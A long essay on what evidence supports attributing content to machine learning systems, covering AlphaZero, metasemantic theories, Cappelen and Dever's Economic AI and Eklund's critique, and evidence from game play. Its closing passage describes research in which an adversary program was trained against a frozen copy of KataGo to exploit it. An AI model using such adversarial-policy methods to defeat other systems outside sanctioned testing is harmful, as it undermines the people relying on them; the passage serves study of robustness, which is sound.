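# Evidence for Attributing Content to Machine Learning Systems: Game Play, Internal Processing and the Responses of Other Systems

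## What it means to attribute content to a machine learning system

Attributing content to a machine learning system means holding that one of its states or outputs is about something, and can therefore be right or wrong about it. A bank employee does this when she reads a credit model's score as meaning that an applicant will probably default. A chess commentator does it when he says that AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, does not mind being a pawn down if its pieces control more of the board.

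It is harder to say what would make the commentator's remark literally true. The literal reading implies that something in the program concerns the number of pawns, that something concerns space, and that the program weighs one against the other. Games in which AlphaZero gives up a pawn and wins are some evidence for this. The Chess.com article *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* reports further evidence from training, during which AlphaZero's internal states first came to match the material count of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, more and more closely, and later drifted away from it. One would expect this result from a player that had learned that pawns are not everything, but also from a network that had come to respond to some complicated set of board patterns that goes along with winning and that no chess player would call either "material" or "space". Choosing between these descriptions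 requires a view about what would make either of them correct, which further games alone would not provide.

### The systems

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number, called its activation. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) uses the phrase "internal representations" simply to mean these activations. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) accept this engineering usage but object to sliding from it to the philosophical sense, in which a representation has content.

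Training sets the weights through an automatic procedure that runs the network on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the gap. No engineer decides what a particular unit should respond to. AlphaZero's examples came from self-play, in which a system learns a game by playing against copies of itself. According to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*, DeepMind combined self-play with reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) and search. In this tree search, the program tries out possible future moves and replies before choosing a move, using the network's estimates to focus on the promising ones.

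A conventional program is easier to interpret than a trained network. ChessBase, a chess news site, describes Stockfish's evaluation function as breaking a position down into named concepts such as king safety, so anyone can check in the code whether Stockfish takes king safety into account. AlphaZero's network has no such labelled parts. The name "AlphaZero" also refers to more than one trained network. ChessBase shows the preferences of four networks, each from a separate training run, in the same well-known opening position. Two of them gave one reply a probability above 85 per cent, and the other two gave a different reply about 90 per cent. An attribution of content to "AlphaZero" may therefore be true of one trained network but not another.

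Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks too. They are trained largely to predict the next word, or part of a word, in enormous quantities of text. Their outputs are sentences, but that alone does not settle whether content can be attributed to the systems themselves.

### Content, vehicle and error

The content of a state or output is what it represents, correctly or incorrectly. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as a pattern of activations or a printed score. On a paper map, the ink lines are the vehicle, and the content is that the river runs north of the town.

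Researchers who study the insides of networks often use the word "feature" for both a vehicle and its content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers, where "feature" sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes means something in a picture, such as a dog's snout. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that this confusion obscures the difference between two lines of research, one into which contents a model represents and one into which parts of the model carry them. A researcher can locate a vehicle exactly and still be wrong about its content. The paper also distinguishes a content from the attitude a system takes to it, since believing that the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire. The description "does not mind being a pawn down" attributes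 both a content and an attitude.

Content makes error possible. Smoke in a forest means fire, in one sense of "means", but it cannot be mistaken, because if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts a patient's measles spots with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well. Thoughts, like the sentence, keep their content when they are wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The error is the mismatch between the content of the person's state, *cat*, and its target, the paper. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) sets a demanding standard for the kind of representation it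 considers, requiring that a mismatch count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not just in the judgement of an outside observer. Much of the later worry that observers merely project content onto machines depends on whether any network meets such a standard.

Some things have content because people assign it to them. The sign "%" means *per cent* because people have agreed to use it that way, and a credit model's output reads "high risk" because engineers attached those words to a range of numbers. Hardly anyone would deny that the words have content in this sense. The dispute is over whether anything in the system has content that does not simply come from the label.

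None of this settles anything about consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories of content are not usually accounts of how anyone grasps a meaning or is conscious of it, and the same is true of most of the theories below. Some philosophers do think that genuine content depends on conscious experience. Without that premise, evidence that a state is about pawns is not evidence that the system feels anything, nor does a lack of feeling count against the state having that content.

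### What fixes content and what is evidence for it

Metasemantics is the account of which facts give a state or output its content. The claim that the word "cat" refers to cats is part of semantics. Metasemantics concerns what makes English speakers refer to cats when they say "cat", according to the New Books Network's summary of Daniel Cohnitz and Jussi Haukioja's *Foundations for Metasemantics* (2025). Externalists explain this by facts about the world around the speaker, and internalists by facts about the speaker.

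A theory of content helps researchers choose tests for content in a network by identifying the properties that matter, just as chemists can test whether an unfamiliar clear liquid is water because they know which properties make something water. People can often manage without such a theory. They recognised water for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was made of, and they understand each other's remarks without a theory of meaning. But they understand each other because they share a language, bodies of the same kind and much of their surroundings, so this skill helps far less with a list of activations.

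Whether content depends on a system's history or its present organisation affects what counts as evidence for it, as a thought experiment of Donald Davidson's, which Landau and Keren apply to machines, illustrates. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. If content depends on history, the duplicate's states have none, at least at first, but if it depends on present organisation, they have whatever content the original's states have. Now suppose that a random fault filled a computer's memory with exactly the weights of a trained chess network. If history fixes content, the trained network's log is central evidence, and the accidental copy lacks the history it records. If present organisation fixes content, the log is at most indirect evidence of what one could find out by examining the weights. The philosopher Nicholas Shea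 takes a middle position, on which the accidental duplicate begins without settled content and acquires it as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure.

Views of this kind have already changed experiments. Several groups of researchers had found that they could tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and one group described this as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state which carries information is not a belief unless the system uses it. According to Williams and colleagues, that criticism led other researchers to build new datasets and to test whether altering the states changed the model's answers. Evidence will depend on theory in the same way for the Economic AI, an imagined system whose outputs supposedly have content because of the games it simulates and the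 way stock indices react to it. The reactions of stock indices are evidence of content only if such reactions help to determine that content.

### The main theories and the evidence they call for

On the simplest causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it. Informational theories replace causation with a statistical link. In Fred Dretske's strict version, a state of type R indicates a condition C if and only if, given suitable background conditions, P(C | R) = 1. This leaves no room for error, since R then never occurs without C. The causal theory also fails to allow for error. If a fox at dusk triggers the state that dogs normally trigger, the fox counts as one more cause, and the content becomes *dog or fox*. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of a person wearing glasses that flip the visual image,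 who reaches the wrong way although the visual states carry as much information as before. Anyone who accepts a theory of this family, repaired to allow for error, will want statistical evidence of how well activations, recorded for thousands of inputs, predict the property in question. Researchers train small models called probes to provide this evidence.

Teleosemantic theories use functions to explain how a state can misrepresent. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating dogs and fail to do so. In his later work, Dretske tied a state's content to what it has acquired the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan tied content instead to the state's consumers, the systems that use it, and to the relation between state and world that they have relied on to do their job.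 Several teleosemanticists hold that learning, as well as evolution, can confer functions, so their theories could apply to trained networks. The relevant evidence is the training record (which examples, which rewards, which mistakes led to corrections) and an account of what the rest of the network does with the state.

A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground, and structural theorists think some internal states work the same way. On their view, content comes from a match between the relations among states and the relations among things. Researchers can measure such matches by calculating how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then comparing the resulting table with the table for another network or for the things themselves. Landau and Keren deny that a good match settles content, citing Gröger and colleagues (2026),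 who showed that larger models offer more chances for accidental matches. Many previously reported matches disappeared once Gröger and colleagues corrected for this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that two models can share a geometry while responding to different properties of their inputs. So a structural theorist needs a match across many states that remains after correcting for chance, and preferably some sign that the network uses it.

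Functional-role theorists hold that a state's content depends on its role within the system, which includes what causes it, which other states it leads to and which outputs it promotes. Chess suits this view unusually well because a bishop is defined by how it moves and doesn't stand for anything outside the game. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts that Piantadosi and Hill have adopted Gilbert Harman's version of the view, conceptual role semantics, for language models. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) object using the example of an AND-gate, a device that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The 1s and 0s could be high and low voltage or bright and dim light, and a thing with that structure might be a representational system or just an electrical panel. If roles do fix content, the best evidence comes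 from interventions, which are deliberate changes to an internal state that reveal what depends on it.

Interpretationists hold that a system's states have the contents that the best interpretation of its behaviour as a whole gives them. The best interpretation is, roughly, the one on which the system does what is reasonable given the information it has. On this view, AlphaZero prefers space to a pawn if attributing that preference, along with many other states, makes the best sense of thousands of its moves, even if no activation pattern corresponds to the word "space". Wu considers a related view, Frances Egan's, on which contents are posits of the theorist, and points out that something must still make one physical system eligible for such treatment and another not. For interpretationists, the relevant evidence is a large body of behaviour, especially in strange positions where a wrong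 interpretation would lead to wrong predictions.

The meaning of a word may also depend on the history of its use. Saul Kripke held that "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to the man, whatever the present speaker believes about him. Others explain meaning by a community's conventions or, like Paul Grice, by speakers' intentions. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs have no literal meaning because meaning requires intentions of a kind the models cannot plausibly have. An opponent can reply that a model's English sentences belong to a language that already has meanings, whatever happens inside the model. One would decide such a case by examining where the model's words come from and how speakers use and correct its output. A pattern of activations inside AlphaZero has no such history, since no community has used it to say anything.

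### Ducks and decoys

Suppose a network sorts photographs by what they show. One of its units activates strongly for photographs of ducks and equally strongly for photographs of decoys, the painted wooden birds that hunters float on ponds. People who agree on these measurements can still disagree about whether the unit means *duck*, which would make its response to decoys an error, or *duck-shaped thing*, which would make both responses correct.

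On the crude causal theory, the unit's content is *duck or decoy*, so responding to a decoy is not a mistake. On Fodor's revised theory, the content is *duck*, since decoys activate the unit only because ducks do, and not the other way around. An experimenter could test this dependence by retraining the network to ignore decoys and checking whether it still responds to ducks, then retraining it to ignore ducks and checking whether it still responds to decoys.

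On a teleosemantic account, whether a response to a decoy is an error depends on what happened in training. If the training photographs included decoys labelled "not a duck", each response to a decoy led to a correction, and any response that survives is an error. If an auction house trained the network to find anything duck-shaped for its catalogue, the same response is a success. If no decoy appeared in training, a unit that tracked ducks and a unit that tracked duck shapes would have received identical feedback, so the training record does not determine which of the two the unit represents. Dretske describes the same difficulty with certain ocean bacteria, whose tiny magnets lead them down to oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet near the surface draws them up to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to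 indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

A structural theorist can learn almost nothing from a single unit, so she would examine the whole layer to see whether it groups photographs of decoys with those of geese and herons or with those of toys and carved wood. A functional-role theorist would trace the effects of the unit's activity. If it raises the activation of other units that respond to feathers and flight, that favours *duck*; if it feeds only into a comparison of outlines, that favours *duck-shaped thing*. An interpretationist might show the network a close-up of a decoy in which the grain of the wood is visible. The network would be easier to interpret as sorting ducks if its answer then changed, and as sorting shapes if its answer stayed the same.

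The network prints the word "duck" under the photograph. The word means *duck* by the conventions of English, so it is false under a picture of a decoy. But the unit that produced the word may mean *duck-shaped thing*, which is true of a decoy.

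## An imagined economic AI and the argument that its outputs have content

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, philosophers of language, imagine a machine whose outputs may have contents that nobody could put into English, unlike the duck detector's two candidate contents. Their Economic AI helps guide the global economy, and people find it very obscure. They suggest that each of its outputs means a probability distribution over sets of strategies for playing certain games. The outputs would get this meaning from the simulated games the AI plays and from how major stock indices (weighted averages of many companies' share prices) typically react to its outputs.

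The example takes up about a page of *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024). It makes little sense without the ideas that lead up to it, the first of which involves a mortgage.

### SmartCredit and the score of 550

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published as a book in 2021), Cappelen and Dever describe a woman called Lucie who applies for a mortgage. An AI system named SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank rejects her application because the score is too low. If Lucie asks what the 550 means, the bank can tell her that it measures her creditworthiness. If she asks why it means that, the bank can say much less. Cappelen and Dever point out that even if the system printed "Lucie is high risk" instead of a number, the output would not mean that merely because it used those words. Someone would still have to explain what connects the output to the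 risk.

A sceptic can deny that there is any content to explain. On the view that Cappelen and Dever call No-Content-Just-Evidence, the 550 has no content, and the bank uses it as evidence, as a doctor uses a raised temperature. SmartCredit could then mislead the bank without ever being mistaken. *Making AI Intelligible* starts from the opposite impression. Nikhil Mahant's review identifies the book's essential premise as the claim that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human texts. The book offers less to readers who need persuading of this than to readers who already share the impression and wonder what could explain it.

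Cappelen and Dever think that philosophers already have the materials for an explanation, but in a form that suits only humans. Kripke's account of names starts with someone who gives a thing a name and continues with speakers who pick the name up from one another. SmartCredit has never taken part in such a naming. But in a more general version of the account, some early contact with a thing links a word to it, and later use preserves the link. Training could then create the link, and SmartCredit's contact with creditworthiness would come from the records of past borrowers.

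Cappelen and Dever do something similar with the philosopher Timothy Williamson's principle of knowledge maximization. Roughly, the principle says that the right interpretation of a speaker is the one that credits her with the most knowledge. SmartCredit probably doesn't know anything, so they count the knowledge of the people who use its outputs instead. They also admit that this kind of abstraction may have limits, because a machine might differ so much from people that no single account of content would cover both.

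### Alien content

People knew what they wanted to learn from SmartCredit. Suppose instead that lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. Researchers feed an AI system hospital files, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and it picks out a crucial factor, pointing to some patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor may be an unnoticed parasite. It may also be something that cuts across every category people have, so that they would struggle even to say what sort of thing they were looking for. Cappelen and Dever call contents of this second kind alien.

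In one of their stranger examples, a map-making AI might keep revising its methods of projection until nobody could recognise its products as maps. Another is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. It prints English sentences, but if they mean anything at all, they might express only constraints on probabilities, and nothing that could be true or false.

Matti Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, a chapter of the collection *Communicating with AI* (2026), distinguishes kinds of strangeness that these examples mix. The mysterious cause of early death resembles Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to green things observed before a certain date and to blue things not observed before then. Eklund would not call a language alien for containing "grue", because the word is still a predicate, though a peculiar one. He reserves the term "alien" for languages whose parts are nothing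 like names or predicates, and for languages whose nearest equivalents to sentences have no truth conditions (conditions under which they would be true).

The Economic AI's supposed contents look alien in this last way, since a probability distribution is not true or false as "the applicant will default" is. But "a probability distribution on sets of strategies" is a phrase of English, and game theorists often write such distributions down. Only the particular distributions could be beyond what people can express, because of their size. In game theory a strategy is a complete plan for every situation that could arise. If two players lend or hold in each round and see each other's choice afterwards, a plan for two rounds needs an opening move and a reply to each of the opponent's two possible openings, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans. For n rounds there are 2^(2^n − 1) plans, so a game of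 only five rounds has 2³¹, more than two billion, and nobody could read a list that gave a probability for each.

People who cannot state an AI's content might settle for a similar content of their own, or one that captures part of it, as a description captures part of a painting. Or they might try to acquire the alien content itself. If a system's red light flashes for a property that has no name, people could coin the word "gloobish" and define it as "having whatever feature the AI picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy, but they would learn no more about the property than someone who cannot read Greek learns about the meaning of a Greek sentence by quoting it. Cappelen and Dever would prefer "gloobish" to mean the property itself, and to get that meaning through people's deference to the AI. Whether people can defer to a machine in this way depends on how the machine's signal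 got its content, so the metasemantic question remains.

### The pet rock and the ascent to meta-metasemantics

A machine might also get its contents in an alien way. Cappelen and Dever hold that metasemantic facts are contingent. Names refer through chains of use partly because speakers care about those chains, and names could have worked differently in a community that ignored the chains and went by descriptions. They raise the possibility that what "snow is white" means for GPT-3 depends on how Common Crawl, a web archive that supplied training text, extracts and stores pages. An alien mechanism like this could still produce familiar contents, so the possibility is separate from that of alien content.

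Once we allow such possibilities, it is hard to know what to rule out. In Cappelen and Dever's example, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions and belongs to no chain of uses. Alex replies that those requirements are for humans, that rocks mean things by having quartz crystals in various places, and that this one has a cluster on its upper left. Alex's reply is hopeless, but anyone who takes alien metasemantics seriously needs to explain why.

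Cappelen and Dever use an analogy with recessions to look for a limit on what could fix content. Creatures without banks, money or jobs could still have a recession, because a recession is a slowdown in economic growth and their bartering could slow down. But their recession could not consist in everybody needing a haircut. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, whatever fixes content must help to explain how something comes to have truth conditions. A history of reacting differently to snow and to rain might help to explain this, but the position of some quartz cannot.

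That deals with the rock only if Alex and Beth agree about what content is. For a system whose contents lack truth conditions, Cappelen and Dever turn instead to meta-metasemantics, which explains why certain facts, and not others, fix content. If Kripke is right that a chain of uses determines whom "Aristotle" refers to, one can ask why the chain does this rather than the descriptions speakers have in mind. They suggest it is because people use names to pass on information about distant things they track imperfectly. Names serve that purpose better if the chain determines what they refer to, since a speaker with a false description of Aristotle can still pass on what others know about him.

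The quartz also fails this test. Supposing that its crystals mean that it is snowing doesn't improve anyone's dealings with the rock or make those dealings easier to understand.

### The argument

Cappelen and Dever present the Economic AI in a few sentences and do not number their premises. Written out in steps, with one assumption made explicit (the sixth), the argument is this:

1. The Economic AI plays simulation games, both internally and with other game-playing systems, and major stock indices typically react to its outputs in certain ways.
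2. These facts link each output to a probability distribution on sets of strategies.
3. The point of content is to allow rational assessment of what a system does and of how it passes from one content-bearing state to another.
4. Given its design, people should assess the Economic AI by how well it guides the economy and by how well it configures itself internally to spot opportunities for doing so.
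5. Treating the linked distributions as contents makes best sense of the AI as assessable in those ways.
6. If attributing content on the basis of certain facts makes best sense of a system as assessable in the appropriate ways, those facts fix its content.
7. Therefore the games and the index reactions fix the content of the AI's outputs, and each output means the distribution linked to it.

Cappelen and Dever ask their readers to suppose that the games link outputs to distributions, and they do not describe any mechanism for this. The example is therefore no evidence that a real game-playing system has outputs of this kind.

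Eklund discusses a language devised by Agustín Rayo in which strings of symbols, all of one category, correspond systematically to sets of possible worlds (complete ways things might have been). He remarks that such correspondences are easy to invent and asks what justifies treating them as representations. A "superficialist", in his terminology, would be satisfied with the correspondence itself. Cappelen and Dever require more, so the argument needs its premises about assessment.

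The grounds they give also differ from those in some of their other work. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* describes the view in their 2021 book as pure externalism, on which causal relations to the environment alone determine meaning and reference. But some of the games said to fix the Economic AI's contents take place inside it. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from observations of what ChatGPT does and conclude that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. On this view, according to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), observers make sense of a chatbot by attributing a rich set of attitudes and capabilities to it all at once. It would be hard to begin that way with the Economic AI, which does not converse with anyone.

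### A toy version with three signals

A small invented case makes the argument easier to examine. A system emits one of three signals, A, B or C. Simulated agents then either lend their money or hold on to it, and a stock index rises or falls. After many rounds the record looks like this:

| Signal | Agents lend | Agents hold | Index rises | Proposed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 70% | lend 0.8, hold 0.2 |
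| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | lend 0.5, hold 0.5 |
| C | 20% | 80% | 30% | lend 0.2, hold 0.8 |

On the proposed reading, A means the distribution that gives lending a probability of 0.8 and holding a probability of 0.2. Lending and holding are the only strategies in a one-round game. A two-round game would have eight strategies, four of which begin with lending. An opening lending rate of 80 per cent would then show only that those four have a total probability of 0.8, not how it is divided among them. A distribution on sets of strategies can record that total without dividing it.

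The internal games supply the options and their weights. Someone who knew only how the index behaved would know that A goes with a 70 per cent chance of a rise, but that figure is not about lending.

Games with other systems make it less likely that the 80 per cent is a quirk of the simulated agents, which the designers may have programmed to respond this way. If several lending programs from other companies also lend in about 80 per cent of rounds after receiving A, the signal has a use between systems with no common designer, which is the sort of case that signalling theorists study.

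The index connects the signals with money outside the simulation. Its percentages differ from the lending percentages, but a simple assumption relates them. Suppose that real banks respond to the signals as the simulated agents do, and that the index rises in five-sixths of the rounds in which they lend and one-sixth of those in which they hold. The chance of a rise after A is then

0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7,

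and the same calculation gives 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. So the index figures are just what one would expect if the signals concerned lending in the actual economy, although other readings of A would fit them as well.

David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), observes that many theories of mental content rely on information, on use, or on both. The table covers only use, in the sense of what happens after a signal, and leaves out what the system was responding to when it emitted A. Cappelen and Dever's description of the Economic AI has the same gap, since it includes the indices' reactions to the outputs but no condition of the economy that the outputs track. Without such a condition, it is difficult to say when an output would be wrong.

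Suppose we add a condition to the toy example: holding pays 1 and lending pays d − 5p, where d is the demand for loans and p is the proportion of agents who lend. Lending becomes less profitable as more agents compete for borrowers. When demand is 5 and 80 per cent of agents lend, lending pays 5 − 5 × 0.8 = 1, the same as holding, so nobody gains by switching. The two payoffs are also equal at a lending rate of 50 per cent when demand is 3.5, and at 20 per cent when demand is 2. Now suppose the system emits A when demand is only 2. Agents who lend get 2 − 5 × 0.8 = −2 and would have done better to hold, so the distribution linked to A is wrong for this market.

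Here, attributing content helps with the assessment. An auditor might find that profits collapsed after an A. If A means the distribution with lending at 0.8, she can blame the system for sending A when the market was weak, or the banks for ignoring A when it was strong. She could not tell from the profits alone which had happened.

### Eklund's objection to the hierarchy

Eklund thinks Cappelen and Dever have moved to a higher level of theorizing without good reason. If one can ask why a chain of uses fixes a name's meaning, one can ask the same kind of question about the answer, and about the answer to that. Cappelen and Dever readily accept this. "We endorse this endless hierarchy of theorizing," they write in the 2021 book, and the only limit they see is the practical one of how much people can process and grasp.

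Eklund thinks the trouble is more than practical. Metasemantics concerns what makes things mean what they do, so an endless series of levels is an endless series of dependence. One fact gives a word its meaning, another makes it the case that the first fact does so, and the series never reaches a fact that needs no further support. Many philosophers think such a series is impossible, and even someone who allows it in principle may doubt that there is one behind every meaningful word.

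Eklund proposes to replace the hierarchy with a general metasemantics, a single account of what determines the meaning of any expression in any language. Theories about English names or credit scores would be applications of it. A general claim does not bring about its applications, any more than the statement that all metals conduct electricity makes copper conduct it, so no chain of dependence begins. Cappelen and Dever call knowledge maximization a meta-metasemantic principle, but Eklund sees no reason to regard it as more than a metasemantic principle general enough for narrower ones to follow from it.

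Eklund also does not think that AI is needed to show that existing theories are too narrow. Davidson's swamp duplicate is already a problem for any theory that ties content to evolutionary history. Eklund argues that the duplicate is also the more convincing case because it so closely resembles a person, whereas talk of an AI's contents may be just a convenient way of speaking.

Cappelen and Dever begin a defence in their footnotes. They doubt that much more than terminology is at stake in the suggestion that one should always look for a single metasemantics with different settings for different cases. One could equally ask for a single account of how everything in the world depends on everything else. For them, the question is whether such an account would lose interesting generalisations about particular areas. A theory of how names work may be informative where an enormous conditional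 covering names, connectives, maps and credit scores is not.

They also leave open how meta-metasemantics relates to dependence. It might describe a further fact on which the metasemantic fact depends, which is the reading Eklund attacks, or it might fill in conditions that the original explanation left out. Someone who says that a match lit because a person struck it can add that there was oxygen in the room. This makes the explanation more complete without starting a series of higher-level facts. If meta-metasemantics works like this, the purposes for which people use names are part of a fuller account of why "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle, and one can keep adding conditions for as long as it is useful.

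This is probably their best reply, but it means conceding most of what Eklund wants, because an account with all its conditions specified looks very much like a general metasemantics. Cappelen and Dever might regret losing the higher levels when they turn to very strange machines. If content's role is to explain action, and a machine does nothing that resembles acting, they propose to ask what role action plays and look for a counterpart in the machine, though a general theory could include this question too.

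The concession does little damage to the argument about the Economic AI. One can restate the argument with a single principle, that facts of any kind fix a system's contents if attributing contents on that basis makes best sense of the system as assessable in the appropriate ways. This removes the regress, but the principle now has to give the right results for everything, including some very simple machines.

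### Thermostats and hammers

A thermostat set to 20 degrees closes a switch when the room gets colder than that, and the closed switch starts the boiler. Anyone can assess the thermostat by how well it keeps the room at 20 degrees. Reading the closed switch as meaning "it is below 20 degrees" even allows the auditor's distinction between the system and the banks. If the room stays cold, the switch may have failed to close, or it may have closed and the boiler did not start. The general principle therefore seems to imply that the switch has content.

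A defender of the argument could accept that thermostats have content, since that content is meagre and does not imply that thermostats have opinions. But she could not say the same of hammers. People can assess a hammer by how well it drives nails, but no state of a hammer is about nails. So a thing does not have content merely because people can assess its performance.

The requirement that the attribution make best sense of the system has to exclude the hammer, and does so fairly easily, because supposing that a hammer means something doesn't help anyone judge it. The thermostat is a harder case. An engineer who knows at what temperature the switch closes, and that the boiler starts when it does, can find the fault without supposing that the switch means anything. Similarly, if the auditor knows that A usually leads agents to lend in 80 per cent of rounds, and that this is a bad idea in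 a weak market, she could hold the No-Content-Just-Evidence view and still write an excellent report.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever tell a story about a bank's program and conclude that its overarching goal does not determine the content of its outputs. In the toy case, the system has the same goal of guiding lenders well whether it emits A or C, so the goal cannot explain why A and C differ in content. At most, the goal gives a reason to explain the difference by appeal to the games.

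A better defence starts from the word "rational". The premise about the point of content concerns rational assessment, both of actions and of the steps from one state to the next. Someone who makes a fortune picking shares by horoscope has done well but reasoned poorly, and we can't judge her reasoning without a view about what her thoughts were and whether one supported another. When Cappelen and Dever turn to the Economic AI, they replace rational assessment with an assessment of how well the AI guides the economy and configures itself internally. But the AI could guide the economy well through a poor method that happened to work, as the horoscope did. Most of the support for content must therefore come from assessing its internal configuration. This is also where the Economic AI could differ from a thermostat, which goes straight from temperature to switch with no intermediate steps to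 judge.

Two versions of the toy system show the difference. One keeps a running estimate of the demand for loans, d, calculates the best lending rate as (d − 1)/5, and emits the matching signal. The other emits A, B and C on a fixed timetable that, by luck, has suited the market so far. Both could produce the same table, since the table records only what follows each signal, and both could guide lenders equally well for months.

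The estimating system takes a step from a demand of 5 to a lending rate of 0.8. If a fault made it go from 5 to 0.5 instead, that step would be a mistake in calculation even if it happened to do no harm in the market. The timetable contains no step that could be a mistake of this kind. This defence risks being circular, because we can call the step a calculation only after deciding that the states before and after it are about demand and lending. But the auditor could gather evidence on that point by checking whether some internal state rises and falls with demand, and whether changing that state by hand changes the signal as the formula predicts.

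## Evidence from how systems play games

A program can play noughts and crosses perfectly without working anything out. Fewer than 6,000 positions can arise, so a programmer can store a good reply to each one, and the program only has to look up the current position. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations in this way. There are finitely many possible conversations of a limited length, so a large enough table could hold a sensible reply to everything a person might type. The machine would pass any test of conversation, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence.

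The toy signalling system that ran on a lucky timetable had a similar weakness, but it could eventually fail, whereas Block's machine never does, so no outward test exposes it. Holger Lyre's *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) considers how far Block's objection applies to game programs. Lyre thinks it counts against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because Deep Blue relied on grandmasters' knowledge and on examining more than 100 million positions a second. This stretches the comparison, since Deep Blue worked out continuations from positions that nobody had stored. Lyre finds the objection much less plausible against AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because AlphaGo learned to play, first from human games and then from self-play. But a learning procedure can also fill in a table, and some of the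 pricing programs discussed below are just tables.

The size of Go is a better reason to set Block's machine aside. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No machine could store a separate reply to each position, so a strong program has to treat positions alike when they have something in common. Good play over many games is therefore evidence that the program responds to some features that matter for winning, but it is much weaker evidence about which features these are.

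Lyre's answer to whether AlphaGo plays Go depends on the kind of meaning involved. If a Go stone, like a chess bishop, has only a functional role, AlphaGo can learn that role without contact with anything beyond the board. On this view, AlphaGo does play Go. Lyre also takes a reason for saying no from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a god creates an exact copy of part of England that exists for two minutes, and someone in it goes through the motions of a calculation. On Lyre's reading, Wittgenstein would deny that this person is calculating, because no shared practice surrounds the activity. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo does not play Go, because it takes no part in the human practice of the game. Lyre sets this radical view aside for practical purposes, since the programmers gave AlphaGo unambiguous rules.

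Someone who agrees with Lyre about stones can still doubt that a program has the concepts players use to discuss a position. The Tromp–Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, cover placing, capturing and counting stones, but not "living" groups. Players came up with that idea because it helps them predict what will happen. A program might have the same idea, or something narrower that usually gives the same results.

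### Why winning is weak evidence

Take two hypotheses about a strong Go program. On one, it has the concept of a living group. On the other, it uses a shortcut that gives the same verdict in nearly every position that comes up. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence E on the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(E | shortcut) / P(E | concept).

Suppose a program would win 99 per cent of its games whether it had the concept or relied on a shortcut. A thousand wins would then leave the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged, because each win is equally likely under both. Now suppose that, in a position where the shortcut fails, a program with the concept would make a misjudgement 5 per cent of the time and a program with the shortcut 95 per cent. A single misjudgement would multiply the odds in favour of the shortcut by 0.95/0.05 = 19. These figures are invented, but they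 show why researchers look for unusual positions instead of collecting more victories.

Some changes to a position should not change the answer. *TsuGO* (2026), a test of language models on Go problems, rotates the board, reflects it and swaps the colours of the stones. A model that had memorised a diagram would tend to fail when it was rotated. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency is not enough. Experimenters also need small changes that alter the right answer, or that distinguish use of the concept from use of a likely shortcut.

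### How KataGo loses

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even with the best play.

KataGo, a freely available Go program, learns through self-play and uses tree search, much as AlphaZero does. Its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. During training, it also predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game.

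In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

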